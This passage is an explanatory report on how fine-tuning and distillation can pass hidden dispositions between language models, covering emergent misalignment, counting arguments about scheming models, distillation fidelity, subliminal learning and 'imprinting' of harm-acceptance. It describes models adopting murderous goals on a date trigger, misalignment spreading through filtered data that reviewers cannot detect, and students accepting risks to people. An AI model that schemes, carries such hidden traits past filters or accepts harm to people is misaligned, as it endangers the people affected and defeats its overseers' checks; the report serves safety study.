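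Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data as well but was better aligned overall. They found no strong case of one. The misalignment was broad, but it affected some questions more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterward. Much of the outcome therefore seems to depend on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

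In later work, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In unrelated conversations, it then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century and described the telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, although no training example had shown them. The fine-tuning data and the model's earlier knowledge together determined its response to a date that was not in the fine-tuning data.

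The company's client plans to fine-tune the student on its own letters, which could change how the student handles passwords even if no letter mentions one. We have no particular reason to expect a bad result, since the trained behavior is harmless, but the bird names were harmless too, and few people would have predicted their effect by reading the training data.

### What a count of functions can and cannot show

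Some writers have tried to predict untested behavior by counting possibilities. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later. According to one counting argument he examines, only a few specific goals would make a model behave well for the intended reasons, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training. There are therefore more kinds of schemer, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith does not endorse this strict version. He gives some weight to a looser one, in which having many ways to end up with a schemer is a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

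Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, that the same reasoning would predict that networks almost always *overfit*, meaning that they do well on their training examples but badly on new ones from the same source. This is because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. In practice, networks usually do well on the new examples too. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no good reason to treat every function, or every goal, as equally likely.

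Defenders of the counting argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, answer that it should count weight settings or programs rather than functions. Suppose a network's weights amount to 100 bits. If a function requires 20 of those bits to have exact values, the other 80 are free, so 2⁸⁰ settings compute it. Only 2⁷⁰ settings compute a function that requires 30 exact bits, so random weights are 1,024 times as likely to produce the first function. A network that memorizes its examples and does something arbitrary elsewhere needs many exact values, so counting weight settings does not predict that networks will always overfit.

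Mingard and colleagues' results support this way of counting. Their P(f), the share of random weight settings that compute f, predicted well which functions training would find, but they could measure it only for small systems. To revive the counting argument, defenders would have to show that schemers take up a larger share of the weight settings that fit a language model's training than other models do, and nobody has measured this. One can guess that goals such as "gain power" have short descriptions, but the descriptions would have to be short in the "language" of that architecture, and the optimizer and the order of training may matter too.

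Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting is also limited, because overfitting means failure on new inputs from the same source as the training data. A student that differs from its teacher only in how it handles stray passwords does not overfit on invoices. Similarly, the 100 BERT models all generalized well to new sentences from their training source, but some got every question of the doctor-and-lawyer type wrong. The absence of overfitting therefore shows that counting functions is a poor way to predict what training does, but not that training produces the intended behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

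The probability of unintended behavior depends on how likely training is to produce each function. If P(f) is the weight of each function before the data arrive, then

P(unintended | data) = (total weight of unintended functions that fit) / (total weight of all functions that fit).

Suppose one intended function and a million unintended functions fit the data. If the intended function takes 20 bits to describe, each of the others takes 50, and each extra bit halves a function's weight, the probability of unintended behavior is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there are still a million unintended functions, but 100 of them take only 22 bits. Those 100 together have 25 times the weight of the intended function, and the probability of unintended behavior rises to about 96 percent.

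The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of underdetermination. In *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2024), he argues that any finite evidence about a language model fits infinitely many misaligned rules as well as the aligned one. Some of these rules would lead to misaligned behavior only later or in a situation that has not yet come up. He concludes that no one can ensure that a language model is aligned.

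Critics object that the same argument would give us reason to doubt gravity, since all our evidence about gravity also fits a theory in which it stops working next year. Nobody doubts gravity on those grounds. Arvan answers that trusting the simplest explanation may be safe in nature but not in a language model, because learning algorithms can have complex and unintended consequences. The evidence on inductive bias partly supports each side. Networks tend to learn simple functions, so a disposition that starts for no reason on an arbitrary date is unlikely to arise by chance. But emergent misalignment shows that the generalization a network tends to learn can still differ from the one its developers intended.

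Arvan is right that a record of outputs cannot by itself prove how a model will behave in untested situations. It does not follow that the model will probably behave badly there, or that it lacks the values its developers wanted. A student model may report every stray password it comes across, even though its record on invoices also fits a million functions that would not report them. To estimate how likely the model is to report them all, the company would need evidence about which of those functions its training procedure tends to produce.

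## How closely does a distilled student match its teacher?

The company still has its old assistant, the teacher, so the engineers can get its answer to any prompt they can write. Students still often differ from their teachers, sometimes even on the data they trained on. How much they differ depends on the loss, the prompts, and whether the optimizer can find weights that reproduce the teacher's answers.

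### The distillation loss

A network that chooses among several options, such as possible next tokens, first computes a number for each one, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ).

The number τ is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent at τ = 1, it gives them about 53, 30 and 17 percent at τ = 4.

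Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed the standard distillation loss in 2015. In the form that Stanton and colleagues use, the student minimizes

L = α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_KD, where L_KD = −τ² Σⱼ tⱼ ln sⱼ.

Here tⱼ and sⱼ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for option j at temperature τ. L_label is the ordinary loss on the correct answers, and α is its weight. With α = 0, the student learns from the teacher alone. At τ = 1, L_KD equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus a constant. At very high temperatures, minimizing L_KD is nearly the same as matching the teacher's logits, and every option counts equally, including those the teacher almost never chooses.

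The teacher's full output probabilities are called *soft labels*, while a *hard label* is a single answer. Soft labels give more information per prompt. A soft label gives the probability of an answer in one query, whereas the engineers would need around 10,000 sampled answers to estimate a probability of 1 percent to within about a tenth of its value.

This extra information helps most when data are scarce. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students, one on a teacher's soft labels and the other on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a tenth of the teacher's training data, the student with correct labels reached 35.4 percent accuracy and the distilled student about 60.8 percent. With all the data, distillation added only 2.1 points. Replacing the soft labels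 with the teacher's hard labels reduced the gains. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes added less than a point, so the teacher's particular probabilities matter as well as their softness.

For a language model, a soft label has tens of thousands of entries, most of them close to zero. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) points out that most of the unlikely tokens therefore provide nearly the same training signal, even if their logits differ. However detailed a soft label is, it describes the teacher's output at only one position in one text. A student may also pick up traits of the teacher that appear on other prompts, but the loss does not require this.

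### Training on text that the student writes

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to predict each token of a text that the teacher or a person wrote. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that this controls the student's behavior only in the contexts those texts provide. In use, the student continues from its own words. If it has a 0.1 percent chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not, about 39 percent of its 500-token replies will contain at least one such token. After that token, the student is continuing a text unlike those it trained on.

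*On-policy distillation* addresses this mismatch. The student writes a reply, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard version, which minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence,

KL(s‖t) = Σ s(y) ln[s(y)/t(y)],

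where s(y) and t(y) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the reply y. The sum weights each reply by how often the student writes it.

The direction of the KL divergence affects which differences between teacher and student it penalizes heavily. Suppose the teacher gives one reply 95 percent of the time and another 5 percent, while the student always gives the first. The divergence from teacher to student is infinite, because the student assigns zero probability to a reply the teacher sometimes gives. The reverse divergence is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats. On-policy training that minimizes the reverse divergence can therefore reach a low loss even if the student leaves out a minority of the teacher's behavior.

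*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes token-level comparison, which compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities separately at each position, from sequence-level comparison, which also accounts for how each token affects later ones. The most common implementation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, checks only the token the student wrote. Another, which takes more computation, compares only the student's most probable tokens.

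*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a further weakness of checking only the sampled token. Updates are weak when the student is confident, even if the teacher disagrees, because the softmax function gives the direct update to the token's logit a factor of 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for that token. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The paper proposes matching the two models' probabilities for the token directly, which avoids this extra suppression.

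The teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens and use the same conversation format, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models. Otherwise the loss compares mismatched positions without producing an error message. The company can meet this requirement because a Mamba network can use a Transformer's tokenizer.

On-policy distillation also trains the student on contexts that the student produces, which ordinary distillation may miss. But each reply still starts from a prompt in the engineers' collection. If every prompt is an invoice or a letter, the student's replies are unlikely to create a situation where it finds a password.

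### A teacher that can answer any question

Engineers distilling a model can give the teacher an unfamiliar input and record its answer. Someone who trains a model to predict crop yields from the weather can't do the equivalent, because the data come only from weather that occurred. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation assume a learner with no labels from the target distribution, so they don't apply to distillation. The engineers' difficulty is knowing which prompts to construct.

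*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies what can be proved about distillation when the learner has access to the source model itself. It adapts *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*, in which the learner sees random inputs x₁, …, xₙ from an unknown distribution D, each with its correct label. In *PAC-distillation*, the learner gets the same inputs and the source function f, for example as the weights of a network, so only D is unknown.

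Let F be the class of possible teachers and G the class of possible students. An algorithm (ε, δ)-distills F into G with n samples if, for every f in F and every distribution D, it returns a student g in G such that

P(error(g) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where error(g) is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) for a new x from D.

If F and G are the same class, the problem is trivial, because the algorithm can return the teacher. It becomes interesting when the student has to take a different form, as in the company's case.

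Suppose first that F can be distilled into G to any accuracy and that there are only N possible inputs. Let D give every input the same probability, so that a single disagreement produces an error of 1/N. A student with an error below 1/(2N) must agree with the teacher everywhere. So G contains an exact copy of each teacher's function, and an algorithm that has the teacher can find that copy without any samples.

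Boix-Adserà proves that about ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough when the inputs form an infinite list, such as prompts of any length. The algorithm draws its samples, finds the longest prompt among them, and returns a student that matches the teacher on every prompt up to that length. The student can be wrong only on longer prompts, which are probably rare. The algorithm uses the samples only to set this length, since the teacher supplies all the answers.

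This takes about 3,000 samples for an error rate of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 696,000 in the earlier example of a program with 1,000 settings. When the teacher is available, the number of samples no longer depends on the size of the class.

The result changes if no student in G can match the teacher exactly. Boix-Adserà gives an example with m pairs of inputs. The teacher always answers no, but every available student answers yes to exactly one input in each pair. The best student errs on the less common input in each pair. Access to the teacher doesn't help identify that student, because the input frequencies depend only on D. The algorithm may need at least m/(20,000ε²) samples to come within ε of the best student, which is 500 million samples for a billion pairs and ε = 0.01.

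This example should worry the company's client, because a Mamba network's fixed-size state may prevent it from copying a Transformer exactly. If the student has to make mistakes somewhere, minimizing its average error puts them on rare prompts.

Being able to query the teacher can also reduce computation. Suppose a teacher network takes 1,000 yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only 10 of them. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy random examples takes about 1,000¹⁰ steps. An algorithm that can query the network recovers the function exactly on every input with probability 1 − δ. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ), where d is the number of inputs and k is the number that matter. Here that is a few thousand, apart from a constant factor. But the algorithm requires knowing in advance that at most 10 inputs matter, just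 as testing a finite-state machine requires knowing a limit on the number of states.

Boix-Adserà notes that extracting a *decision tree* (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) from a network is computationally hard if one can only run the network. He gives an efficient algorithm that also uses the network's internal activity and assumes that each intermediate step of the tree is a weighted sum of that activity.

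Unless the student matches the teacher exactly, these guarantees limit only the average error on D, so they allow the same failures on rare prompts as before. The sample bounds also don't account for computing time. No practical procedure can search for a student that agrees with the teacher on every prompt up to a given length. Engineers use gradient descent, which may miss a matching student even if one exists.

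### Students that fail to match their own training data

Stanton and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in 2021. Their main measure was agreement, the share of images for which the student and teacher choose the same class. They considered two main explanations for low fidelity. The first, *identifiability*, is that the student matches the teacher on the distillation data, but those data don't determine the teacher's answers elsewhere. The second, *optimization*, is that the student doesn't match the teacher even on the distillation data.

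They began with an easy case, training LeNet-5, a small network, on 200 images of handwritten digits and then distilling it into a network with the same architecture using up to several hundred thousand images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 percent of test images.

A larger network gave a very different result. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, to copy another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. When they added synthetic images from a generative network to the distillation data, test agreement between student and teacher rose but stayed below 80 percent. The student was often more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it fails to copy the teacher, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

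In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues tried many kinds of data augmentation with an ensemble teacher that averaged the predictions of five ResNet-56 networks. At a temperature of 4, blending pairs of images gave the highest agreement, 86 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for simple crops and flips. Random noise and images from unrelated sources lowered agreement. Distilling on images that the teacher had not trained on still gave only about 85 percent agreement.

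Perhaps little of this agreement comes from the teacher. Two accurate classifiers agree on many images simply because both are right. If one is 95 percent accurate and the other 75 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent of images, even if neither learned from the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from independently trained teachers. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

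With 50,000 synthetic images added to the distillation data, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher on 95 percent of the data it had trained on. With a combination of three heavy augmentations, agreement on the training data fell to about 60 percent, although the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could have matched it perfectly. Yet the same combination gave better test agreement than some augmentations that were easier to fit. A student needs varied examples to learn how its teacher behaves, but those examples are also harder to match.

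Stanton and colleagues distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into a student with the same architecture. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 percent of the training data. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, it agreed on 83 percent. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, lowered the agreement.

In this setting, at least one perfect solution exists, namely the teacher's own weights. Stanton and colleagues started the student at

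θ = λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_random,

where λ is the fraction of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, it reached the lowest possible loss and agreed with the teacher almost 100 percent of the time, and larger values of λ also worked. Giving the student the weights from which the teacher had *started* its training made no difference: test agreement was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent from random weights.

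Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimization was the main cause of low fidelity. They found similar results with another family of image networks, with a larger image dataset, and with the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Increasing the student's size had little effect.

Their conclusion doesn't resolve the identifiability problem. The larger students didn't match the teacher even on the distillation data, so the problem never arose for them. A perfect optimizer would fix that mismatch, but more than one function would still fit the data. The test images also came from the same source as the original training images, so even the LeNet result shows only that two networks agree about handwritten digits, and we don't know whether they would agree about an unfamiliar image, such as a photograph of a cat.

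The company also can't use the solution that worked, because starting the student more than a third of the way to the teacher's weights requires both models to have the same architecture. The starting weights that Moudgil and colleagues gave their student may help for a similar reason, but Stanton and colleagues did not test such students.

Lanzillotta and colleagues partly revise this picture. They trained students on different fractions of the teacher's data, and the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also tended to agree more with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100 percent. On images, the distilled students' internal features resembled the teacher's more closely than those of students trained on correct labels did. On language data, the distilled students' features often resembled the teacher's less than those of students trained without distillation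 did. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from image classifiers to the company's assistant.

### Fidelity in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 families, with students of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They tested the students on 19 tasks in mathematics, everyday reasoning and following instructions, and compared three methods: training on answers the teacher wrote, minimizing the reverse KL divergence, and training partly on the student's own text.

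Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's performance in mathematics by 10.4 percent over ordinary fine-tuning, but the largest student's by only 0.2 percent. Small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1 percent of problems in one arithmetic set and 94.5 percent in another. This agreement is weak evidence of a close match, because simple arithmetic problems have one right answer, so any two models that can do arithmetic will usually agree.

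Students that agreed more with their teachers were not generally more accurate. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.63 on the set of problems with 94.5 percent agreement, and it was weak on most other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. In mathematics, this overlap had almost no relationship with accuracy, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.01, none of them statistically significant. The overlap measure counts shared sequences of words, so it could miss the same argument made in different words, but a measure based on meaning gave nearly the same ranking. The students still depended on the teacher. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from about 56 percent to 6 percent.

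A student can also learn from a teacher during *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compares such a student's ten most probable next tokens with those of its teacher and those of a baseline model trained without a teacher. The overlap with the teacher, divided by the overlap with the baseline, was between 0.95 and 1.01 for teachers of 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the student was about as similar to the baseline as to its teacher. A weaker teacher of 0.5 billion parameters raised the ratio to as much as 1.12 and made the student perform worse. These ratios give only the relative size of the overlaps, and all the models may have agreed closely on ordinary text. Still, they are a reason not to treat a distilled model's good performance as evidence that it copied its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language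 Models* (2026) similarly notes that compressing a model, including by distillation, can change its social biases in ways that standard performance scores do not reveal.

Fidelity also includes matching how much the teacher's answers vary. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They trained ten students on one sampled answer per question, the usual shortcut and the one the company took. The students gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. Small random changes to the starting weights also made the students less similar to the teacher and to each other.

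Cui and Pei then measured how well the variability in a student's answers tracked the teacher's, using a correlation score (R²). The score was 0.071 with one recorded answer per question and 0.138 with five. A method that also weights the teacher's and student's answers by their reliability raised it to 0.152. All these scores are low, and the last is about the same as the 0.151 for direct fine-tuning. The evidence that students' answers are narrower than the teacher's is also mixed. In a separate test, 20 students shared the same starting weights and the same teacher answers. Their answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's, a difference Cui and Pei consider negligible.

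Recording only one answer per input matters most for rare situations. Over thousands of similar invoices, the teacher's less common answers will appear in the record about as often as the teacher gives them. But suppose the engineers add one password scenario, and the teacher reports the password nine times out of ten. The recorded answer has a one-in-ten chance of showing the teacher doing something else, and the student would then train on that. If the engineers sampled five answers instead, the chance that most of them would be unusual is less than 1 percent.

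## Do a teacher's dispositions reach situations that the distillation data never covered?

Suppose the engineers leave out password scenarios and train the student only on the teacher's answers about invoices and letters. The student may still pick up something about how the teacher treats passwords. Experiments since 2025 show that a student trained on a teacher's text about one subject can acquire the teacher's preferences about another, even when people who read the text find no sign of those preferences.

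### A preference that travels through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) created a teacher by instructing a language model to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and kept only the replies that consisted purely of numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, without the owl instruction. This student preferred owls much more strongly than the original model did, an effect they call *subliminal learning*.

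The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for control students, whose teacher had no favorite. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on any lists of numbers might change which animals a model names.

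Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. In another version, the researchers trained students on the teacher's written reasoning about math problems, keeping only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. These students also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

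The researchers checked whether the filters had missed any hints by asking language models to classify the data, giving models the data as examples in a prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. Lists from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano transmitted its preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Qwen2.5. A hint with a general meaning should have worked on both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

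### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher has moved slightly from those weights, one small enough gradient step toward matching its outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the student is trained on.

A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from the shared start by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, for the inputs used in distillation. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. To reduce the squared difference, gradient descent moves the student's weights by

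Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²,

which is never negative. If the teacher's movement was itself a small gradient step that reduced some loss, such as a loss on questions about owls, then the student's step also reduces that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out where the shared start enters the argument: it gives the teacher and the student the same J.

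Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + 0.1b, and its output on the owl question is b. Training on owls raises the teacher's b by 1, so its output on number prompts rises by 0.1. The student has to raise its own number output by 0.1. It could raise a by 0.1 and leave b alone, or raise a by 0.2 and lower b by 1. Both changes fit the number data perfectly, so the data alone don't determine how the student's output on the owl question changes. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it raises a by about 0.099 and b by about 0.0099. The student moves toward owls, but only about 1 percent as far as the teacher did.

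If there were a second kind of number prompt, with output a + 0.2b, only one pair of values for a and b would fit both kinds, and the student would copy the teacher's whole change in b. If a student's number output were instead a − 0.1b, as it might be in a network that started from different weights, training on the original data would lower its b, moving it away from owls.

The theorem is therefore a result about inductive bias. Many functions that fit the number data would answer the question about owls differently from the teacher, but gradient descent from the same initialization as the teacher favors functions that resemble the teacher's, even on inputs that neither the engineers nor the student saw.

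But the theorem covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't guarantee the same pull at later steps, but gives evidence from a small digit classifier that the pull persists and contributes to the transfer. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher had its original weights and an extra instruction.

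*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a different account that covers that case. A *steering vector* is a fixed pattern that pushes a network's behavior in some direction when added to the network's internal activity. The paper proposes that the instruction acts like a steering vector and that the student learns to add it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured 30 students and found that they had moved, on average, 26 percent of the way along their teacher's direction.

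### How far the teacher has moved

These results seem to conflict with those of Stanton and colleagues, who found that giving an image classifier its teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement between the two. The likely explanation is that their teacher, which trained from random weights all the way to a finished classifier, ended too far from the shared starting weights for the theorem's approximation to be guaranteed to hold. The teacher that favored owls was a finished language model with an added instruction, and other teachers had only a round of fine-tuning, so they would have stayed closer to the shared weights. This explanation is an inference that neither group tested.

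*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which covers small ordinary networks as well as quantum ones, provides some support. It builds on a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues in which a student learned to classify handwritten digits without seeing a digit or a digit label. In Zhang and Chen's version, the ordinary network has ten outputs for the digits and six extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns the digits, and a student with the same random initial weights then learns to copy only the six extra outputs, on images of random noise. As Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, so that its weights ended farther from their initial values, the student's accuracy on digits first rose and then fell. It rose because a teacher that barely changes has little to pass on, and it fell because a teacher that changes too much is harder for the student to copy.

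Their teachers also started from random weights, yet transfer worked over a wide range of distances, so the distance that counts as far must depend on the network and the task. The measures differ too, and a student can move toward its teacher on one measure while still disagreeing with it about a fifth of all images. Stanton and colleagues found that a shared start made the student's internal activity slightly more like the teacher's (a similarity of 0.951 instead of 0.939 in the first part of the network), but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

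A shared start and a short distance do not guarantee that a student picks up its teacher's disposition. In a stricter experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothes, then trained a teacher from it to swap the labels for trousers and sandals. The student started from the original network and copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a narrow ordinary network, the student made the swap 41 percent as often as its teacher, with large variation between runs. It did so less often in wider networks of the same type, and almost never in two convolutional networks. Zhang and Chen explain this by how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs that the student copies. In the imaginary network above, the 0.1 that links b to the number output determines how much shows up.

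### Transfer between different models

The company's teacher and student have different architectures, so they can't share a full set of starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the "same model" condition is necessary. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied the starting weights, training data, data order, size and architecture. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and generated lists of numbers, and students then trained on the filtered lists. They measured the probability a student gave to the animal's name when asked for its preference.

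Many combinations of training settings produced little or no effect, so an average over all runs could hide the cases that worked. Tang and colleagues therefore counted *exceedances*. They trained control students on numbers from a model with no implanted preference, and counted a student as an exceedance if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. Some students would do this by luck, so they estimated how many with a permutation test, which randomly reassigns results between the two groups many times.

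| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
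| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer persisted under every change but became much weaker. There were 774 exceedances across architectures, and chance would produce more than 229 only 5 percent of the time, so the effect is real. But the medians cover only the runs that beat every control, so the typical cross-architecture run probably gained less than 2.5 points. A handful of runs could easily miss an effect this small, which may partly explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no reliable transfer between unrelated models. Shared starting weights mattered more than shared data order in Pythia, but slightly less than shared data in OLMo.

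Tang and colleagues also looked for what carried the preference. They replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These artificial lists retained 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models trained to follow instructions. What carries the preference seems to differ between models, which makes it hard to design a general filter.

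On-policy distillation transferred preferences more consistently. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some with several billion parameters. The students' text never mentioned bears, but the teacher placed words related to its favorite animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared. A teacher's probabilities can therefore cover a subject that the text never mentions. For example, a teacher inclined to report oddities might give slightly more probability to words such as "flag" and "report" in an ordinary letter about an invoice.

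The strength of a teacher's preference only imperfectly predicted how much of it students acquired. Tang and colleagues gave their soft-label teachers a preference, such as one for bears, by training them on documents that mentioned it. Moving those mentions from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference for bears about as strong but substantially reduced what students acquired. Writing the mentions in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

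Most of the detailed results come from small models without instruction tuning, and they concern animals, trees and colors. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability, although the OLMo students lost little of theirs. Both families are Transformers, so even the cross-architecture result involves a smaller change than the company's switch from a Transformer to Mamba.

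### Imprinting through science answers

*Imprinting* tests a disposition closer to the client's concern, which is whether a model will accept a risk of harm to people to get a job done. It trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers on the same 22 short scenarios, but with opposite endings. One teacher became more willing to accept harm and the other more inclined to avoid it.

Both teachers then answered thousands of science and technology questions. The study kept a question only if the unmodified model, a neutral control version and both teachers had each answered it correctly at least once. Students of different teachers therefore saw the same questions with correct answers, and none of the material involved harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. None has the same base model as the teachers, although Qwen2.5 is an older, related model.

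The test was ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model acting as a manager must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided the risk 56.3 percent of the time and the harm-accepting teacher 24.9 percent, a gap of 31.4 points. After training on the teachers' science answers, the two Qwen2.5 students avoided it 58.7 and 31.0 percent of the time, a gap of 27.7 points. The gap between the two Granite students was 23.5 points. Training on science answers therefore passed on about 88 percent of the difference between the teachers to the Qwen2.5 students and about 75 percent to the Granite students.

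The harm-avoiding students also became more cautious in general. In control scenarios where only property was at risk, they chose the practical option less often than the untrained students. The shift is therefore partly a general preference for caution over usefulness, and some of the gain in harm avoidance may come from avoiding risks of any kind.

On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks that measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, the students showed no consistent order. The teachers hardly differed there either, which makes this less surprising. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 30.7 percent of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 31.4 percent. The result shows that willingness to accept harm as a manager is a separate disposition from willingness to help a user cause harm, so a company that tested only refusals would have missed the change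 in the first.

The effect also depended on the teacher's model family. *Imprinting* repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, but their students differed less, and the Granite students barely differed. The study did not isolate the cause. A reader could not have predicted from the answers alone that one pair of teachers would have a large effect and the other almost none.

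In an on-policy version, which used no text written by the Qwen teachers, the gaps shrank to 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 points for Granite but remained statistically significant.

### Divergence tokens

If two teachers both answer a science question correctly, their answers must differ in wording. A *divergence token* is a point in the text where the teacher that wrote it and the teacher with the opposite disposition would choose different tokens, given the same preceding words. To find these tokens, *Imprinting* ran both teachers over every answer and compared their most likely next token at each position. Only about 2 percent of positions were divergence tokens. They were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one, and these words were divergence tokens in only some of the places they occurred.

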